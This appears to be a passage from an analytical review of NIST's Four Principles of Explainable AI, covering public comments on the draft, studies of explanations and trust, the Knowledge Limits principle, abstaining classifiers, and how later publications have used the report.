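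The final report summarises the experiments as showing that people could simulate a less transparent model better than a more transparent one, perhaps because of information overload. That is true of the eight-fact model, whose clear version was the hardest of all to simulate. But the summary leaves out that the clear two-fact model was the easiest, as the researchers had predicted.

How a system presents feedback also affects when people stop looking for more evidence. *Four Principles* stated in 2021 that two-way conversations with an explaining system did not exist, but chatbots have since made them common. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) compared gist feedback with exact, verbatim feedback in user studies. Gist feedback may have helped participants stop searching when more information would have added little, while verbatim feedback encouraged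 them to keep checking when the evidence was ambiguous. A loan officer with routine cases might prefer gist feedback, and an auditor might prefer verbatim feedback.

### Whether explanations build trust

The draft report assumed that a system's failure to give reasons can affect how much people trust it. Hadjimichael asked what evidence showed that explainability leads to trust. The Center for Data Innovation thought a rain forecast that gives no reasons but is right nine times out of ten could earn more trust than one that gives reasons but is right seven times out of ten. It cited an experiment in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019).

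They recruited 327 people, of whom 286 gave valid responses. Each participant labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, and then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's verdicts on display. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw highlights on the four words that most influenced the verdict, and some saw highlights on four random words. Participants then filled in a questionnaire on trust, with these average scores:

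| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The Center correctly reported that accuracy mattered more than explanations, and that either kind of explanation lowered trust in the best classifier. It did not mention that faithful explanations made people more likely to copy the classifier's mistakes, even though they reported trusting it less. With the 97% classifier, participants abandoned a correct label for the classifier's wrong one in 36% of possible cases when they saw faithful explanations, 17% when they saw random words and 6% when they saw no explanation.

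The behavioural result is weak evidence, since the best classifier made only one mistake in each set of tweets and each group had only about 30 people. Papenmeier and colleagues themselves call the behavioural measure ambiguous. The result still counts against the Center's suggestion that false explanations would be unlikely to mislead people. The Center based that suggestion on participants' distrust of the 3% classifier, which was wrong almost every time. A study of highlighted words on simple classifiers also provides little evidence about how people respond to a chatbot that argues for its answer.

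These results support Haga and Vickers, who told NIST that trust is undesirable when a system is unreliable, and that explanations should match people's trust to its performance. An explanation that makes people accept more errors has failed, even if it raises their trust. The final report still lists increased trust as a benefit of explanations in its section on risk, although it also says that missing reasons "can affect" trust, which allows for an effect in either direction. The executive summary does name accuracy among the characteristics that support trustworthiness, as the Center wanted.

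Part of the difficulty may be that researchers have combined explainability, which is about whether people know how a system works, with interpretability, which is about whether they know what its output means for them. *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate precursors of trust and sets out to develop psychological measures for each. Researchers could use such measures to ask which kind of knowledge leads people to trust a system.

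### Comparing AI with people who explain themselves

The draft report also reviewed how well people meet the four principles, as a baseline for AI. People do poorly in many of the studies it cites. For example, jurors often misunderstand forensic scientists' explanations, and people readily give reasons for choices they never made.

Haga and Vickers suggested cutting this section because it offered no way to measure the comparison, mixed studies of novices and experts, and covered only human weaknesses. If NIST kept it, they wanted a comparison with people who explain things for a living, such as teachers and journalists. Hadjimichael found the section interesting but could not see what it contributed to the principles. Microsoft welcomed it as informative.

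Two campaign groups worried that comparing AI with humans would excuse bad systems. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted a "significantly higher standard" for AI, because designers have more control over their systems than anyone has over human minds, and because people question a machine's decisions less when the machine seems objective. The Future of Life Institute accepted human performance as a baseline but asked NIST to say it was not a threshold of acceptability. The final report keeps the comparison without that caveat. It notes that people disagree about whether to hold machines to a higher standard but does not take a side.

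The campaigners' worry is reasonable, but NIST's definitions already rule out the worst reading, that an AI system only has to explain itself as well as people do. A system that confused jurors as much as forensic scientists do would fail the Meaningful principle. Comparing systems with people is more useful for deciding whether to replace a person with a system. A bank making that decision would need to know whether applicants learn more from the system or from its loan officers, and studies of jurors don't measure that.

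Haga and Vickers were also right that strengths of human explanations were missing. Elsewhere in the final report, Phillips and colleagues describe a neuroscience professor who explains one finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and a friend. The Meaningful principle calls for this ability to adapt to the listener, but the section on human explanations doesn't mention it.

### How much an explanation can leave out

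The professor's friends get a simpler and therefore less complete account. Hadjimichael warned that most users may not understand a fully accurate explanation, while one that everybody can follow may be of little use to anyone, and he asked NIST to discuss this trade-off. The final report does so, using the example of a tornado warning, which is brief so that people act quickly. But the report does not specify how much an explanation can omit before it becomes inaccurate.

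In the hiring example, Broniatowski and colleagues noted that "you did not make the cut" is a fair summary only if the model assesses qualifications. If it also uses race or gender, the technical account of points and boundaries stays the same, but the gist is that the company may be discriminating. A short explanation can safely leave out most of the arithmetic, but not the use of race or gender, because knowing about it would change what the applicant does next.

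NISTIR 8367 suggests a way to ease the tension. If explanations and interpretations serve different needs, a developer can supply both instead of seeking one compromise. The final report likewise says that a system may count as more explainable if it can produce more than one type of explanation. Each type would still have to describe the same decision correctly.

An interpretation can also mislead, because whoever writes it has to decide what the details amount to. Broniatowski imagines a system for doctors that estimates a 5–10% chance of bacterial infection and recommends against antibiotics. The suggested interpretation is that the chance of antibiotics helping is "virtually nil". Yet he also says that an expert might reasonably prescribe them anyway, because it is better to be safe than sorry. The 5–10% estimate supports both readings, but a doctor who saw only "virtually nil" would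 not know there was a choice to make.

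## Whether the principles can be applied, and how later research has used them

Researchers can measure how faithful an explanation is and how well people understand it. But a developer checking a system against NIST's principles still has to decide which measurements count and what score is good enough. Several commenters on the draft report thought it gave too little help with this.

The draft called regression models "self-explainable" because anyone can read off how much weight they give each input. Haga and Vickers, who had asked whether the draft was meant for judging systems or for supplying a vocabulary, pointed out that few people could make sense of a regression with thousands of inputs, even though its weights can be read in the same way. They asked NIST to work through how well such models meet each of the four principles, which the final report doesn't do. Hadjimichael asked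 what guarantees, if any, the principles were supposed to provide.

Another objection came from inside NIST. Denno (2020), in *Thoughts on ITL's Draft Paper on ML Explanation*, described the principles as "archetypes for requirements". An archetype is only a pattern for writing engineering requirements, which people can check about a particular product, such as whether a bridge can carry 40 tonnes. Denno added that he understood why NIST would not want to claim to define requirements so early.

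NIST defends the principles in a similar way, as a roadmap for later measurement. In a 2020 statement quoted by Nextgov, Phillips said, "We're trying to flesh out the field so that discussions can be fruitful." In the final report, NIST expects "the community" to adapt and apply the principles. NIST never offered a test, so it seems unfair to fault it for not delivering one. Still, more practical advice already existed. Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020) pointed out that British guidance from May of that year went "one step further" by showing organisations how to explain different types of AI system.

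### Turning a principle into a requirement

A testable requirement has to name a system, an audience, a question for the explanation to answer, a measure and a pass mark. NIST researchers had already made some of these choices for face recognition in a forerunner of the draft, *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (2020). In one example, a company smartphone unlocks by recognising its user's face. The phone gives the user no explanation but stores one for the company's security audits, so the audience is the auditor.

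For the bank's lending system, the Explanation Accuracy principle might become the following requirement.

| Part | The bank's choice |
|---|---|
| System | The current model for personal loans |
| Audience | Refused applicants |
| Question | "What change would have got me approved?" |
| Measure | Staff re-enter refused applications with only the suggested change, and count how many the model approves |
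| Pass mark | 300 out of 300, chosen at random |

The number 300 comes from a short calculation. If 1% of the bank's suggestions were false, the chance of finding no false ones among 300 would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean result would therefore be good evidence that fewer than 1% are false. To show that fewer than 0.1% are false, the bank would need about 3,000 applications.

Whether 1% is strict enough depends on how much harm a false suggestion does. Denno recommended failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product can fail and trace the consequences of each. He noted that the ways an explanation can fail mirror the four principles, and that the consequences differ between medical diagnosis and lending. A loan applicant who receives a false suggestion might spend a year paying off debts and then be refused again.

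A different audience or question would need a different test. A regulator who asks why the model refused someone could not rely on this test, because a true suggestion can leave out part of the reason. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) proposes a "nutrition label" that rates an explanation on accuracy, elaborateness, faithfulness and interpretability, because audiences need different amounts of each. Many measures exist, and *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) sorts most of them into six groups, including faithfulness, simplicity and stability under small changes to the input.

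The principles are therefore abstract but usable. But the bank makes all five choices, and a rival could choose an easier question and a lower pass mark and claim to satisfy the same principle. A pass mark can also be too high to meet. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki (2026) proved that an AI system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful.

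### The dispute over Knowledge Limits

Knowledge Limits is the hardest principle to turn into a requirement, and commenters disagreed about whether it belonged in the report. The Future of Life Institute called it essential for using AI safely. Hadjimichael doubted that it was feasible or a property of explanations. In his view, it requires a system to govern its own use.

His main example was a classifier whose developers trained it only on birds. It has no concept of "not a bird", so it finds a bird in every picture. The arithmetic inside many classifiers bears him out. They compute a raw score z for each species and convert the scores into probabilities:

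probability of species i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + …)

Suppose a classifier that knows three species receives a picture of a red apple. The colour gives "cardinal" the highest raw score.

| Species | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 4 | 93.6% |
| Robin | 1 | 4.7% |
| Crow | 0 | 1.7% |

The probabilities must add up to 100%, so they show only how likely each species is relative to the others. A rule that withholds answers below 90% confidence would still allow this answer.

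Hadjimichael also considered classifiers that can give every species a low probability. He argued that the principle adds nothing here, because users can already take the low probabilities as a warning. But the principle also requires the system to withhold the answer in such cases. This matters to a loan applicant, who sees the bank's decision but not the probabilities behind it.

The Future of Life Institute anticipated the apple problem when it told NIST that a single probability should not satisfy the principle, because such a number blends different kinds of uncertainty. One kind arises when a familiar sort of image is hard to classify, such as a bird that could be either of two species. Another arises when the input is unlike anything in the training data, as an apple would be. The Institute conceded that few systems could yet flag an input as out of scope. But it listed relevant research,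 including work on measuring uncertainty and detecting unfamiliar inputs, and said this work rarely used the term "knowledge limits".

The final report nevertheless does not discuss how to evaluate Knowledge Limits, on the grounds that "there is limited work". This is a weak reason, since the Institute had sent NIST links to such work and a paragraph summarising it. Phillips and colleagues also kept an inconsistency that Hadjimichael had pointed out. The principle says that a system operates only within its limits, but the report's conclusion says that the system "expresses" them. An explanation can express a limit, but stopping at the limit is system behaviour, so Hadjimichael's complaint about the principle's place in the list holds for the formal definition.

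#### Systems that decline to answer

NIST divides knowledge limits into inputs outside the system's domain and answers with too little confidence. Haga and Vickers asked for literature to support this division, but the final report cites none. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) makes much the same division, between abstaining on outliers, which are unlike the training data, and abstaining on ambiguous cases.

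Schuster also distinguishes two ways to build a system that can abstain. In an "attached" design, one part chooses an answer and another part, often a simple rule that a programmer wrote, blocks it if confidence is low. In a "merged" design, the system learns during training when to abstain. She argues that merged systems can explain their abstentions better because they learn which features of an input are reasons to abstain. A merged lending system might report that it referred an application to staff because the applicant's income records conflicted.

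Her evidence comes from experiments by Thulasidasan and others on a merged image classifier. They never labelled any training picture as one to abstain on. In one experiment, they gave 10% of the pictures random labels and added a smudge to each. In another, they gave random labels to all the pictures of monkeys but added no smudges. They then made heat maps showing which parts of each picture led the classifier to abstain. The maps highlighted the smudge in the first experiment and typical monkey features in the second.

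The classifier had evidently learned which pictures it could not label reliably. However, it had seen smudges and monkeys in training, so the results are little evidence of how it would handle an apple. Schuster may also have overstated the difference between the designs. A bank whose system had an attached rule could change one fact at a time in an application and see which change raised the system's confidence enough for it to answer.

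*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues more broadly against estimating uncertainty with a separate tool, because whether the training data determine an answer depends on which kinds of rule the model can consider. Suppose the data show that an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4. If the rule must be a straight line, an input of 10 gives 20. If any curve is possible, the data leave the answer open. A tool that only measures how far 10 is from the data cannot distinguish these cases. This supports Hadjimichael's doubts about feasibility if the goal is a general guarantee, but an imperfect detector could still catch most apples.

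*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) notes that existing methods for deciding when to abstain protect only predictions, and that none certifies when people can trust both a prediction and its explanation. In a recession, for instance, a bank's model might still predict defaults well but give the wrong reasons for them. If explanations can fail in this way, that is a reason to keep Knowledge Limits in a list of principles about explanations, though NIST did not give this reason.

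#### Who has to notice the limit

The Center for Data Innovation thought the principle wrongly placed the duty on developers instead of operators. It argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of an algorithm, since harm in consumer finance differs from harm in healthcare. In its view, only the operator, such as a bank using the system, can verify that the system is working under the right conditions.

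The Center partly misread the principle, under which a system should identify unsuitable cases and unreliable answers, not predict harm. A developer can build a detector for apples without knowing what harm mislabeling one might cause. But the Center was right that operators know about things a system can't detect, such as a decision by the bank's managers to start using a personal-loan model for small companies.

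*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, summarises international guidance on insurers' use of AI. Under this guidance, insurers should ensure that a system fails safely or passes the case to a person if it cannot be confident enough in new or unexpected conditions. An insurer can meet this duty only if the system recognises when its confidence is too low.

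#### Uncertain answers

John Hyatt worried that the draft would stop systems from giving uncertain but useful answers. A doctor weighing risks might want to know that one diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right and another 25%. He suggested letting a system answer without high confidence if it gives a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty. A system with well-calibrated estimates is right in about 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence.

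NIST did not adopt Hyatt's wording. The final text arguably still permits answers that list probabilities, if the list counts as the output and the system is confident in the list. Hyatt's version would have been clearer and easier to test, because anyone with enough past cases can check whether a system's probabilities are calibrated.

### A proposed fifth principle

Aaron Roth, of the University of Maryland, proposed adding a principle called "verifiability". He had in mind robots, factory machines and self-driving vehicles, which act before anyone can read an explanation. People need to know in advance what these systems might do and whether they will stay within safe bounds.

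Some models are straightforward to verify. If a lending decision tree has eight possible endings, an analyst can read all eight and confirm that none refuses an applicant for having a higher income. An analyst can't check a neural network this way because it has no such short list. Roth expected that self-explainable models could in theory be fully verified, though perhaps with difficulty in practice, and that guarantees would be harder to give for other types of model.

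The final report keeps to four principles. Knowledge Limits, as NIST defines it, concerns a system's behaviour and not its explanations. The same is true of verifiability, so that is not a reason to leave it out. Roth's proposal also deals with a case that the other principles handle badly. Hadjimichael's combat drone may have nobody to receive its explanations during a flight, but people could still examine its possible actions before it takes off.

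### What later publications did with the report

Many later publications take only definitions from the report instead of following its principles as a roadmap, and some of these publications change what the report requires.

*Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023), a policy survey, dates the principles to 2021 but quotes the draft's wording of Knowledge Limits, under which sufficient confidence is enough on its own. That wording would allow the bird classifier to label the apple a cardinal, because it was 93.6% confident, but the final wording would not.

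*Do You See What I See?* (2022), on automated analysis of images and other media, cites the draft and describes the fourth principle as outlining the limits of a system's use. *The Right to Explanation in AI* uses the principles because it finds little firm legal guidance on what makes a good explanation, and says that the explanation should highlight the system's boundaries. The fourth principle restricts when a system may operate, but both descriptions treat it as a rule about disclosure. Under that reading, a bank could use its personal-loan model to assess a company as long as it attached a warning.

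Schuster extends the principles to abstentions, arguing that a system that must give reasons for "all outputs" must also give reasons for declining to answer. That phrase comes from the draft, and the final wording, "outputs and/or processes", supports her argument less directly. But an example in the final report also supports her argument, because it treats "could not find any birds" as both an answer and an explanation.

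Direct academic criticism of the report is scarce. The nearest example is *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), a review of policy in the European Union, the United States and Britain, which swaps the numbers of NIST's two 2021 reports on explainability. It mainly criticises NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. The framework lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and refers to the earlier reports. But the review found that the framework gives only a "coarse overview" of the terms, without describing methods or setting requirements for particular users, and that it largely confines explainability to one item, Measure 2.9, in the part about evaluating risks.

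The complaint seems fair as far as measurement goes. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the online playbook for the framework, tells organisations to document any trustworthiness characteristic they "will not – or cannot" measure. A bank with no test of explanation accuracy could therefore follow this advice by recording that it has none. NIST is now revising the framework.

Others have begun to fill in details that the principles leave open. *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts the framework to Canadian law, scales explanations to a decision's impact, from basic ones at Level I to real-time ones at Level IV. It calls for technical explanations for reviewers, plain-language ones for the people affected and summaries for oversight bodies. Google and IBM had wanted this kind of scale from NIST. It settles the audience and the level of detail, but not how to measure an explanation or what result it needs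 to pass.

Few studies, if any, seem to score systems against all four principles. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) cites the risk framework but uses four criteria of its own: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Fidelity overlaps with Explanation Accuracy, and usefulness with the Meaningful principle, but none of the criteria corresponds to Knowledge Limits. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) concluded that reliable metrics and benchmarks for comparing explanation methods were still hard to establish.

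The report also did not give everyone a shared vocabulary, the other purpose Haga and Vickers thought it might have. In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition of explainability. For example, US regulators defined it by how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defined it by whether the people affected can understand the result.

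NIST has made more progress on documentation, which the final report treats as a way to explain a system's process. A later NIST draft, part of a project that began in 2025, provides templates for describing datasets and models and discusses the trade-off between how informative a document is and how easy it is to understand. The Explanation principle alone does not specify what a bank's documentation should contain, but with a template, an auditor could at least check whether the bank had completed every field.
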